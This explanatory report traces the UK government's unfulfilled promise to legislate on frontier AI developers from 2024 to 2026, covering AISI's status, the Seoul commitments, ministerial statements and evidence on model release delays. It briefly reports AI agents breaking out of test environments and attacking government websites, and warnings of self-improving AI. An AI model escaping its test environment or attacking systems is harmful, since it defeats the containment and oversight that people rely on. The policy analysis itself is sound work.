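# Britain's delayed law on the most powerful AI models, and the emergency powers ministers hold without it

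## What was promised, and what the law covers now

The United Kingdom has no Act of Parliament regulating how companies develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models. The Labour Party promised such a law before it won the July 2024 general election. By December 2026 neither Keir Starmer's government nor that of his successor, Andy Burnham, had introduced a bill, and a minister who wanted to act against a dangerous AI system would have had to rely on Acts written for other dangers.

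The promised law concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about medicine and run errands online without separate training for each task. Building a frontier model costs so much that only a handful of companies try. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek are some months behind. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, found that two recent Chinese models did about as well on cyber tasks as leading models released four to seven months earlier. Britain's largest presence in the field is DeepMind, which began in London in 2010 and which Google bought in 2014, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025).

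American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), and this limits what a British law could do. A foreign company that sells a service in Britain generally answers to British law for that service, but Britain has much less power over the training of a model in California or Hangzhou. The committee therefore goes a little too far when it places those firms beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach.

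### The manifesto and the King's Speech

In its election manifesto, Labour promised to ensure the safe development and use of AI by introducing "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Computer Weekly). LBC reported the pledge on 13 June 2024 in *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants*.

Five weeks later, on 17 July, the new government repeated the pledge in softer terms in the King's Speech. Ministers write the speech, and the monarch reads it to both Houses of Parliament at the start of each parliamentary session, which usually lasts about a year. It announces the government's plans for new laws but has no legal effect. Ministers may also introduce bills that the speech left out, as the Institute for Government points out, so a bill's absence from the speech is weak evidence that the government won't introduce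 it.

In *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the UK government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on" those developing the most powerful AI models. The published text gives the name of a bill in square brackets beside most measures, but not beside the sentence on AI, although the speech and its accompanying memorandum included 40 bills. In *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, the law firm Bird & Bird reported that it found no detail in the background briefing notes either about what the law would contain.

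Half a year after the King's Speech, ministers were still treating it as a restatement of the manifesto. In a written statement from early February 2025, published by the UK Parliament, they cited the speech and said that they "will deliver on our manifesto commitment by placing binding requirements" on the companies concerned. That statement makes it hard for a minister to argue from the speech's wording that the government only ever promised to try.

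### Three commitments in one bill

Ministers made three commitments, and Parliament could enact any one of them without the others. The press and politicians usually speak of them as a single promise, "the AI bill".

Only the broadest of the three, binding duties on the developers of frontier models, is in the manifesto. It does not specify what the duties would be, who would enforce them or what would happen to a company that ignored them.

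Labour had also said it would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding. In February 2024, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, proposed a statutory code that would require AI companies to share their test data, according to Bird & Bird. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, noted in *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* that the manifesto left out Labour's plans to put the voluntary commitments into statute and make developers release safety data, and contained only the simpler promise to regulate. Once in office, Kyle told a *Financial Times* conference in November 2024 that the coming bill would make the voluntary agreements binding, Tech Monitor reported.

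The remaining commitment was to put AISI on a statutory footing, so that its existence, duties or powers would depend on an Act of Parliament rather than a minister's choice. Clark, a technology minister, treated this as separate from the duties on developers in a written answer to Parliament on 14 October (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). She wrote that the government had promised binding regulations and "also" intended to legislate for the institute.

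A statutory footing could mean making AISI independent or giving it legal powers. Kyle described turning it into an arm's-length body, which the state funds but ministers do not run day to day. That would make it independent but give it no powers over companies. An Act could also grant such powers, including a right to examine models before release. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommended independence alone. It warned that companies might stop treating AISI as a trusted technical partner if it became their regulator. It also cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body on responsible uses of AI, which it said was less effective because an earlier government had planned to make it independent but never did.

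Ministers' language about the institute's status loosened over a few months. In October 2024, Clark wrote of a statutory footing. The answer recorded on 15 January (UK Parliament, 2025) referred to a "permanent footing", but a government can make a body permanent, in the ordinary sense, by continuing to fund it. In the statement of early February, ministers said only that the law would "strengthen the role" of the institute.

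### What the companies agreed to at Seoul

The voluntary commitments that Kyle wanted to make binding date from a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May, and by February 2025 it had added more companies to the original list of sixteen. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the first signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China.

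A signatory promises to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training, according to the text quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It also promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. A company might, for example, set a threshold at the point where its model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. It then has to explain how it will keep each risk below the threshold and what it will do if a model exceeds it. If it cannot reduce the risk enough, it has promised not to develop or deploy the model at all, as Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports. Signatories also agreed to publish the safety frameworks that set this out.

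The promise to hold a model back is strict as written, but the company chooses the threshold, measures its own model against it and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA's database of AI governance documents, provides for outside evaluators but gives AISI no right to examine anything, and a signatory that breaks its word faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

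An Act based on the commitments would therefore need to be more specific than they are. A company could easily meet a legal duty to "set thresholds" by setting very high ones, unless the Act or a regulator said what counted as adequate. The Tony Blair Institute considered the commitments a good starting point with industry support, but warned that not all of them would translate easily into legal requirements. It also said the law would need to define "frontier AI", which it called a poorly defined term.

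### AISI's legal position

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It was first called the AI Safety Institute. Kyle announced its present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The institute now has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026).

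AISI is legally part of central government and has no founding Act. It began as a directorate within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 Burnham divided that department's functions among other departments and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, as announced in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Neither this move nor an earlier name change by a minister needed a vote in Parliament, and a future government could also close AISI without one.

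AISI cannot compel anyone outside government either. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says it "has no legal power to compel companies to share models", and changing that would take legislation. It tests unreleased models because their developers let it, an arrangement that broke down for 17 days in the autumn of 2026. No Act entitles it to publish its findings over a developer's objection or to fine a company that withholds information. A developer that disliked what AISI said about one model could withhold the next one.

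The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that AISI "is not a regulator". It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or hear about an incident. Voluntary cooperation also leaves open what happens when AISI thinks a model is unsafe and its developer disagrees, and at present the developer decides.

### Regulating AI where people use it

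British governments have deliberately done without an AI statute. Since 2018, as Ritchie and colleagues show, ministers of both main parties have preferred to regulate AI where it is used, through existing regulators and laws that apply regardless of the technology. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans must satisfy the Financial Conduct Authority about its lending and the Information Commissioner's Office about its customers' data. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, and the Competition and Markets Authority polices competition. These four bodies set up a joint forum in 2020 to coordinate their approaches to digital questions.

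The Tony Blair Institute supported this approach because each regulator knows its own sector and can judge a use of AI in context. But it noted that many regulators lacked money, powers and technical staff, and that some fields, such as educational technology, had no regulator. By its figures, the government had given existing regulators £10 million to build their AI skills, compared with £400 million for AISI up to the end of the decade. Ministers had already conceded in 2021 that regulators might contradict one another or overlap.

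More money would fix some of this, but it would not help with frontier models, because the approach applies only once somebody uses a model. The company that trained the bank's model needed no British licence and had no general duty to show anyone in Britain that it was safe. The European Union, by contrast, also regulates the development of such models. The gap matters most for harm that occurs before release, when a sector regulator has no user to supervise. The committee reports that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) have already broken out of test environments.

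The government has nevertheless held to its position. In the Commons on 20 May 2026, the minister named "robust regulation at the point of use" as one part of the government's approach, alongside AISI and a growing private industry of AI testers. An MP then asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, given warnings that advanced AI could endanger humanity's survival. Westminster Brief records that the minister began his reply by pointing to the regulations that already applied.

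### Acts, secondary legislation and directions

To bind developers, the government would have to introduce a bill in the Commons or the Lords. The first reading is a formality. At second reading, members debate the bill's principle. A committee then examines the text clause by clause, and the House considers amendments at report stage before a final debate at third reading. The other House repeats the process. Once both Houses agree on the text, the King gives Royal Assent and the bill becomes an Act, also called primary legislation. A bill that has not passed by the end of the session normally lapses unless Parliament agrees to carry it over. As of October 2026, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the cyber security of essential services, had reached the Lords, but the frontier AI bill had not had a first reading.

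Acts often leave the detail to secondary legislation, the rules that ministers make under powers in the Act, because making these rules is much quicker than passing an Act. Parliament can usually approve or reject them but not amend them, and a court can strike them down if the minister has gone beyond what the Act allows. The Tony Blair Institute wanted the frontier AI bill to leave technical matters, such as thresholds and access to models, to secondary legislation, since anything fixed in the Act would soon be out of date.

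A direction, which is narrower still, is a binding order from a minister or regulator telling a named organisation to do something or to stop. It too must be authorised by an Act, which has to cover both the organisation and the purpose, and which normally sets out the consequences of disobeying. Without such an Act, a minister can only make a request. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham did this on 30 November 2026, when he asked the AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models.

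## How the bill was postponed, 2024 to 2026

Burnham asked the AI companies for transparency on 30 November 2026, almost two and a half years after Labour promised to bind them by law. Peter Kyle had set the only clear deadline for a bill, and it had passed a year before Burnham's request.

| Date | Who | Promise or decision | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Labour manifesto | "Binding regulation" for the few companies building the most powerful models | None | No frontier AI bill by December 2026 |
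| 17 July 2024 | King's Speech | Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" | None | Ministers named no bill |
| 14 October 2024 | Clark, technology minister | Legislation for AISI, as well as duties on developers | None | AISI still had no founding Act in December 2026 |
| November 2024 | Kyle, technology secretary | A bill to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding | Within a year | The year passed with no bill and no consultation |
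| Early February 2025 | Ministers, in a written statement | They "will deliver on our manifesto commitment" | None | The bill slipped again |
| June 2025 | The Guardian, on ministers' plans | A larger bill that would also cover copyright | The next session | The session opened without it |
| 10 December 2025 | Narayan, AI minister | Updates on the timing of "any consultation" | None | No consultation appeared |
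| 8 January 2026 | Leong, for the government in the Lords | Ministers were still working out at which level to regulate | None | No proposal appeared |
| 13 May 2026 | King's Speech | No AI bill | The 2026–27 session | A minister defended the omission in June |
| 21–22 July 2026 | Burnham | Broke up the technology department | Immediate | AI strategy and AISI went to the Cabinet Office |
| 12 October 2026 | Narayan | "We will legislate wherever necessary" | None | The government added AI clauses to the cyber bill |
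| 30 November 2026 | Burnham | A request to companies and a plan for international talks | G20 presidency, 2027 | No frontier AI bill announced |
| 6 December 2026 | Reynolds, business secretary | Rejected a legal duty to test models before release | None | |

### A bill within a year

The Guardian reported in June 2025 that Labour had planned to introduce a short frontier AI bill within months of taking office, which would have required companies to hand over their largest models to AISI for testing. Most of the later argument was about this duty of pre-release testing, in which an outside body examines a model before the developer releases it. The King's Speech of July 2024 did not mention this duty, and the business news site BusinessCloud observed that the speech "fell short of introducing a bill" on AI.

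At the *Financial Times* conference in November 2024 where he promised to make the voluntary agreements binding, Kyle also said that the government would legislate within the next year. His statement is the best one to measure the delay against, because he was the cabinet minister in charge and was describing a particular measure.

The session that opened in July 2024 ran until the spring of 2026, almost twice the usual length. Ministers could probably have fitted in a short bill affecting a handful of companies if they had made it a priority, so lack of parliamentary time explains little of the delay.

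Ministers had also meant to hold a consultation before introducing the bill, in which a department would publish its proposals and give companies, campaigners and the public some weeks to reply. The consultation paper would have had to specify which companies the law covered and what it required of them. The government never published it and has still not officially answered either question.

In February 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers had expected to publish the bill before Christmas but now did not expect to do so before the summer, partly because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration. That same month, ministers assured Parliament in writing that they would deliver on the manifesto commitment, but they gave no date.

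### The bill grows and loses its date

In June 2025 the Guardian reported that the bill faced a longer delay, of at least a year. Ministers now wanted one comprehensive law covering copyright as well as safety, which would not be ready before the next King's Speech.

Widening the bill to cover copyright made it much harder to pass. Rules for frontier models would have applied to a few firms, most of which had already signed the Seoul commitments. Copyright set AI developers against newspapers, musicians and film-makers, who wanted payment for the work used to train models. Because ministers put both subjects in one bill, the safety rules had to wait for this commercial dispute to be settled. The dispute was still unsettled in June 2026, when a minister closing a Lords debate on AI regulation told peers that she would not "do justice to the topic of copyright".

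Kyle left the technology department in the reshuffle of September 2025, and his deadline passed two months later. On 10 December MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot hold votes. Narayan, replying for the government, acknowledged "a great deal of interest" in its proposals for AI regulation but said he could not predict future sessions. He offered only to keep Parliament informed about the timing of "any consultation ahead of bringing forward any legislation" (Narayan, 2025, in the debate record *AI Safety*).

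Ten months earlier, ministers had written that they "will" place binding requirements on developers. Narayan did not withdraw that statement, but he referred to "any" consultation and "any" legislation, which no longer committed the government to either.

In the Lords debate *AI Systems* on 8 January, the Liberal Democrat peer Clement-Jones (2026) asked whether regulating AI only where people use it gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Lord Leong, replying for the government, said ministers had to be careful about the level at which they regulated. He listed infrastructure, data and models as possibilities, then asked, "At which level are we going to regulate?" He said the government was working with "the community" to find out what was best before it came up with a solution.

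Labour had answered that question eighteen months before. Its manifesto and first King's Speech both proposed regulating the developers of the most powerful models, which is regulation at the level of the model. Leong may have been speaking off the cuff at the end of a debate that had almost run out of time. But if he described the state of the work accurately, the government had reopened a decision Labour had made before the election.

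### The King's Speech of May 2026

Under the timetable reported in 2025, the wider bill should have appeared in the speech that opened the 2026–27 session. *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), delivered on 13 May, began with the conflict in the Middle East and the threats to Britain's energy, defence and economic security. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, an analysis from the professional association for privacy specialists, called any mention of an AI bill "conspicuously absent". SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026), written for technology lawyers, also found no single AI bill in the programme, but it did find measures that would affect AI companies indirectly, including a bill to change how the competition regulator works.

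The programme also contained a regulating for growth bill, which would set up "sandboxes" across the economy. In a sandbox, a regulator supervises a company's trial of a new product and relaxes some of the usual rules. The bill would help some AI firms, but it has little to do with the pledge because it removes rules. Clement-Jones later warned that, according to the government's own briefing notes, a successful trial could lead ministers to permanently remove the rules relaxed for it.

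The omission alone did not prove that ministers had given up on the bill. An hour-long Lords debate on AI regulation on 4 June offered better evidence, because a minister had to reply. According to the transcript republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, asked why the government had dropped the commitment to bind the developers of the most powerful models "in favour of a weaker approach". Clement-Jones called it "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, also Labour, asked when the consultation would start and whether the government would consider regulating AI at the point of development.

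Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, gave no date for a consultation in her prepared reply. She repeated the government's position that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use". As evidence of activity, she mentioned letters ministers had sent to 19 regulators in January, asking each for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI. Lord Harper, a Conservative, then said he had not heard her explain why the government had changed its approach. She replied that regulators understood their own sectors and the risks in them.

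That answer is reasonable, but it doesn't address the law Labour had promised. The debate was formally about a "cross-sector" bill, meaning one set of rules for AI in banking, medicine, policing and everything else. Labour had promised only rules for a few developers. A minister can believe both that a hospital regulator should supervise AI in hospitals and that somebody should examine a frontier model before anyone uses it. Lloyd's "most" and Narayan's "the vast majority of AI" in December both leave room for an exception for frontier models, but neither of them said what would happen to the remainder.

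### Bills without the government behind them

Lord Holmes of Richmond, the Conservative peer who had secured the June debate, had by then spent more than two years trying to get an AI law passed himself. He introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023 as a private member's bill, which is a bill introduced by an MP or peer who is not a minister. The Lords passed it in May 2024 and sent it to the Commons, where it lapsed within weeks because Rishi Sunak called a general election. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025, but it had not become law when that session ended.

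His bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps between them, and put a set of AI principles into law. Businesses using AI would appoint a responsible officer, much as many already have a data protection officer, and developers would have to account for the copyright material in their training data. In June he asked ministers for a similar law, with public engagement and labelling to protect creative work.

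Even if Parliament had passed the Holmes bill, Labour's promises would have remained largely unfulfilled. The bill covers businesses that use AI across the whole economy. It does not single out frontier models, turn the Seoul commitments into law, or change AISI's status.

Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, drafted a bill much closer to Labour's third commitment. It would make AISI an independent statutory body, with the legal functions of testing advanced systems before and after release and advising both the government and Parliament. He said in the June debate that a future government could otherwise close the institute overnight. Lloyd answered by promising the funding that AISI needed, but Tarassenko had asked for statutory status, and a later spending review can withdraw the funding.

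Tarassenko's bill failed at the first stage, when it was not drawn in the ballot held at the start of the session for peers who want to introduce bills. Bills that pass the Lords face worse odds in the Commons, where the government controls most of the timetable. Thirteen Fridays a session are reserved for private members' bills, and MPs who did well in their own ballot get priority on those days. A bill from the Lords needs an MP to adopt it and then waits behind theirs. A single MP can block an undebated bill by shouting "object", and opponents of a bill that is debated can talk until time runs out unless at least 100 members vote to end the debate.

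Ministers can help a private member's bill pass by giving it time or telling their own MPs to turn up and vote. Without that help very few become law, and most of those that do are short and uncontroversial. The failure of these two bills is therefore weak evidence of how much support their contents had. They did show that a bill could be drafted, since a peer without a department's help had produced one on AISI's legal status while the government had published nothing on the subject.

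### Burnham breaks up the technology department

Until July 2026 one ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), was responsible for AI policy, AISI, online safety and the unwritten bill. Burnham abolished DSIT within days of becoming prime minister. *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (Civil Service World, 21 July 2026) described the change as a merger with the business department, although several of DSIT's duties went elsewhere.

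The UK government set out the new arrangement the next day. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. Online safety and telecoms went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Science and innovation joined the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which also took over the unit that screens investments for national security risks. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government. Its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to him.

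*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that experts disagree about whether these changes were wise. They had both advantages and drawbacks for the frontier AI bill. AISI moved closer to the prime minister, and Narayan, previously a junior minister, gained a seat at the cabinet table. But the government did not say in its account of the changes who would now prepare AI legislation. The Cabinet Office owned the strategy, the business department dealt with the companies as an industry, and the culture department had the officials with recent experience of enforcing rules on technology firms through the Online Safety Act. A bill needs one minister who wants it enough to fight for its place in the legislative programme, and after July it was hard to say who that was.

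### The plans that lapsed

On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that ministers under Starmer had worked on compulsory pre-release testing and that the work had lapsed. This fits its June 2025 report that the original short bill would have made companies hand over their models. If both reports are right, the government had settled on a central duty for the bill and worked on it before letting it go, so the silence of 2025 and early 2026 did not mean that it had never known what to put in the bill.

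It is much less certain how far the work got, because the government has not published a draft and "worked on" could mean a few papers for ministers or a set of nearly finished clauses. No minister announced at the time that the work had stopped, so Parliament could not question the decision when ministers took it. Peers were still asking for a consultation in June.

By the time the report appeared, a researcher at Anthropic, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly, and AI agents had reportedly attacked government websites in several countries. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had written to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also confirmed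 that he had not sent cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before, and instead enclosed an article he had written for *The Times*.

He was blunter at Labour's party conference, where he said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. A lawyer Breese quotes thought he was overstating the law.

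### "Wherever necessary"

Narayan changed his tone on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He promised to "use every power at our disposal" and to "legislate wherever necessary". This was weaker than the earlier pledge, because the government could keep the promise without introducing a law if it never found one necessary. Narayan did not say what would make a law necessary, who would decide, or whether he thought frontier models already met the test.

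The rest of the speech suggests that Narayan was thinking more about institutions than statutes. He began with the mills of the Industrial Revolution, where Parliament's laws to protect children achieved little because nobody enforced them. In 1833 the state created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. He concluded that protecting people means "more than simply passing new laws". His point about enforcement is fair, but his example does not support going without a law. The Factory Act of 1833 created the inspectors' posts and let them enter a mill without the owner's consent, a right that AISI's scientists do not have.

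Narayan's written statement to Parliament the same day is a better guide to what the government was preparing. He said the government would make more use of AI to find weaknesses in its software, after two pilot schemes found 1,352 in 18 departments. He also announced plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and work on hardware that could help verify companies' claims about their systems. The only legislation he mentioned was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and he was considering how to strengthen it. The government soon tabled a new clause to the bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world.

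In the same statement he told MPs that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their technology. He also said that ministers had been working with the AI labs and the American government to keep AISI's access to models before release, and that its scientists were evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Securing this access had taken weeks of diplomacy, including meetings in Scotland and New York. The short bill of 2024 would have made providing it a legal duty.

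On 18 November Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a report listing ten gaps in the British framework. Labour had promised to fill several of them, such as the lack of statutory access to models and of safety evidence before release. Governments usually reply to such reports within two months, which would put the response in January 2027.

### AISI's letter and Reynolds's refusal

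On Sunday 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a four-page letter that, according to the Prime Minister's Office, briefed him on the growing risks from AI. The office published the letter on Monday afternoon. Burnham appeared that day before the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs who question the prime minister, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He had discussed this prospect with the institute and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind over the preceding days.

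The letter became public because Burnham asked AISI to publish it. He had good reason to, since it supported what he was about to say. A prime minister who found such a letter inconvenient could have kept it private, and no Act would have required anyone to tell Parliament that it existed. Tarassenko's bill would have made advising Parliament one of the institute's own functions.

Burnham responded to the warning by announcing a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He asked the companies to be transparent, but did not propose a frontier AI bill. He made much firmer commitments on cyber security, saying the government "will pass" the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and "will table an amendment" committing it to review whether the new rules should cover government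 services.

Six days later, on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out the duty Starmer's ministers had worked on. He told the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* that independent testing before release should not become a legal requirement (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He worried that Britain might legislate and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He said that no country could pass such a law on its own. He added that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

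Reynolds was plainer than any of his colleagues had been. He rejected the calls for a new law, while Narayan and Lloyd had avoided saying whether the government still intended to bind developers. His answer in a television interview was not a formal statement of policy, and the Cabinet Office, where Narayan sits, runs AI strategy. But cabinet ministers speak for the whole government unless somebody corrects them.

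### What became of each promise

Binding duties on frontier developers are now only a formal possibility. The manifesto set no date for them, and this Parliament can last until the summer of 2029, so the government still has time to keep its pledge. No minister has told Parliament that the government has withdrawn it. The AI clauses in the cyber bill may also impose some duties, depending on their final form. But ministers have left the frontier AI bill out of one King's Speech, defended its absence and rejected the only duty on which they are known to have done serious work. A frontier AI bill is therefore unlikely without a change of policy.

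The government has in effect dropped its plan to turn the voluntary commitments into law. Kyle promised in November 2024 to do this within a year. Narayan, Leong and Lloyd did not repeat the promise in the debates that followed, and on 30 November 2026 Burnham was again asking companies for voluntary transparency. Reynolds's refusal concerned testing, so a minister could in theory revive only the commitments on risk thresholds and published safety frameworks, but nobody in government has suggested doing so.

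Ministers have not kept their promise to put AISI on a statutory footing, but they have partly kept the looser promises that replaced it. In early 2025 they spoke of a "permanent" footing and a stronger role. The institute has survived a change of prime minister, moved to the centre of government and kept its funding, and Burnham now uses its findings in public. All of this depends on the choices of the people in office. There has been no progress on legislation, which was the test Clark set in October 2024.

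Kyle's deadline and the consultation are simpler cases, because neither the bill nor the paper appeared.

Ministers could claim to have kept only their weakest undertaking, which was to "seek to establish" appropriate legislation, as they said in July 2024. If the Guardian's account of the lapsed work is accurate, they did seek to do so. But that is a legalistic reading that few voters would accept, and it conflicts with the written statement of February 2025.

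### How to recognise a firm commitment

The government announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill at the same time as the frontier AI bill, but named only the cyber bill in the papers that accompanied the King's Speech of July 2024. A name usually means that a department has won a place in the legislative programme, against competition from other departments, and that officials have begun to work out what the bill will contain. Even so, ministers took sixteen months to introduce the cyber bill, in November 2025, the month in which Kyle's year ended, and it was not yet law in December 2026.

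Naming a session matters almost as much, because anyone can check when the session ends whether a minister who promised a bill "this session" has delivered it. "In due course", "when parliamentary time allows" and "wherever necessary" set no deadline, so no one can show that a minister has missed it. Kyle's "within a year" did set a deadline, which is why his is the only promise here with a clear date of failure.

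Short of introducing a bill, the strongest sign that ministers intend to legislate is a published draft. Outsiders can then see who would be bound by it and what would happen to a company that disobeyed, and a committee can take evidence on it before the formal stages begin. Lord McNally proposed this for AI in the June debate, recalling his work on the committee that examined the Communications Act 2003 in draft. A consultation paper is a weaker sign, since ministers can consult and then do nothing, but it does put their proposals on record.

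The verbs "will introduce" and "will table" commit a minister to an act that others can observe, whereas "consider", "explore" and "keep under consideration" describe only what ministers are thinking about. The Prime Minister's Office used both kinds on 30 November, writing "will pass" about the cyber bill and "has asked" about the developers of frontier models.

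## The reasons for not legislating, and how they stand up

Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test models on the grounds that Britain might lose access to them and that no single country could pass such a law. Other ministers have cited economic growth and the speed at which the technology changes, and Burnham has put his hopes in an international agreement. The argument about access is the most serious of these, and the one with the most evidence to test it against.

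### Two kinds of access

Reynolds spoke of losing "access to the frontier models" without saying whether he meant British customers' access, which depends on developers selling their models here, or AISI's, which depends on developers letting it examine models before release. A law could affect the two differently.

If an Act barred companies from offering a frontier model in Britain until an outside body had examined it, a developer would have to wait for the results, spend engineers' time on the tests and trust the examiners not to leak anything. It could avoid this by launching in the United States and coming to Britain later, or not at all. Ministers would learn whether a company's threat to stay away was serious only after Parliament had passed the Act, and British firms might then be working with older models than their competitors.

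The argument is stronger still if the American government intervenes. If Washington tells an American company not to show a new model to foreign testers, and British law forbids the company to sell the model until British testers have seen it, the company can obey both governments only by keeping the model out of Britain, even if it wants to cooperate with AISI.

Officials also fear that a new regulator could make AISI lose its early access to American tools, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. A company that volunteers a model for testing can also offer unpublished details and its engineers' help, but under inspection it has reason to hand over only what the Act demands. The Tony Blair Institute used a similar argument in 2024 against making AISI the regulator. Giving the powers to a separate body would meet the Institute's objection, but it might not reassure the officials,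 because a developer that resented the regulator could still respond by cooperating less with AISI.

### What 375 model releases reveal

The best evidence on customers' access is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research organisation where Ritchie and his colleagues wrote their history of British AI regulation. GovAI's researchers collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They looked for those that reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or never, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

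The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, or roughly 41 and 26 releases. The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, and nine others to causes such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready.

These figures give Reynolds some support, since they suggest that companies hold products back from places with stricter rules. But those rules were mostly about data protection, especially the use of personal data to train models. Products that handled images, sound or live video had more trouble than text products. Meta had the worst record, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. A duty to let somebody test whether a model can help with a cyber-attack would raise different problems, and companies might find it easier or harder to accept than data protection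 rules.

Britain also missed very little of importance. It never had to wait for whichever model then ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, although European developers could build on the model as soon as American developers could.

GovAI's researchers cannot fully separate the effect of law from other causes of delay, because nobody can observe when a company would have launched a product in Britain if the law had been different. They call their attributions tentative, and describe regulation as the primary cause of a delay but not necessarily the only one. Companies' public explanations are also an imperfect guide to their motives, because a company may prefer blaming a regulator to admitting that its product was unfinished.

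The comparison between Britain and the EU comes closest to a natural experiment. Their data protection laws are broadly similar, yet the EU had more delays, which GovAI attributes to tougher enforcement and to regulators who took longer to explain how the law applied to language models. Euronews (2026), reporting the findings in July, also cited a rigid framework and a lack of clarity. If uncertainty deterred companies as much as strictness did, a clear Act might do less damage than years of hints that one was coming. But Britain and the EU also differ in other ways, such as language, so a chatbot that works well only in English is ready for Britain long before it is ready for Poland.

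The study is much less informative about laws aimed at AI itself. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models came into force only in August 2025, so the data cover just ten months of them, and nobody could enforce them until August 2026. Reynolds's argument depends on how companies behave under an enforceable frontier law, and the data end too early to show that.

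In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in Britain or the EU, but they restricted several specialised models to approved users. The researchers suggest that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation.

### How testing stopped and resumed in 2026

Events after May made that suggestion look right. In June the American government blocked exports of Anthropic's latest models. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, the US Department of Commerce worried that users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic withdrew Fable, which it had sold widely, and Mythos, which it had offered only to approved users. A fortnight later Washington let Anthropic supply some trusted American firms, as reported in South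 China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), and wider access followed.

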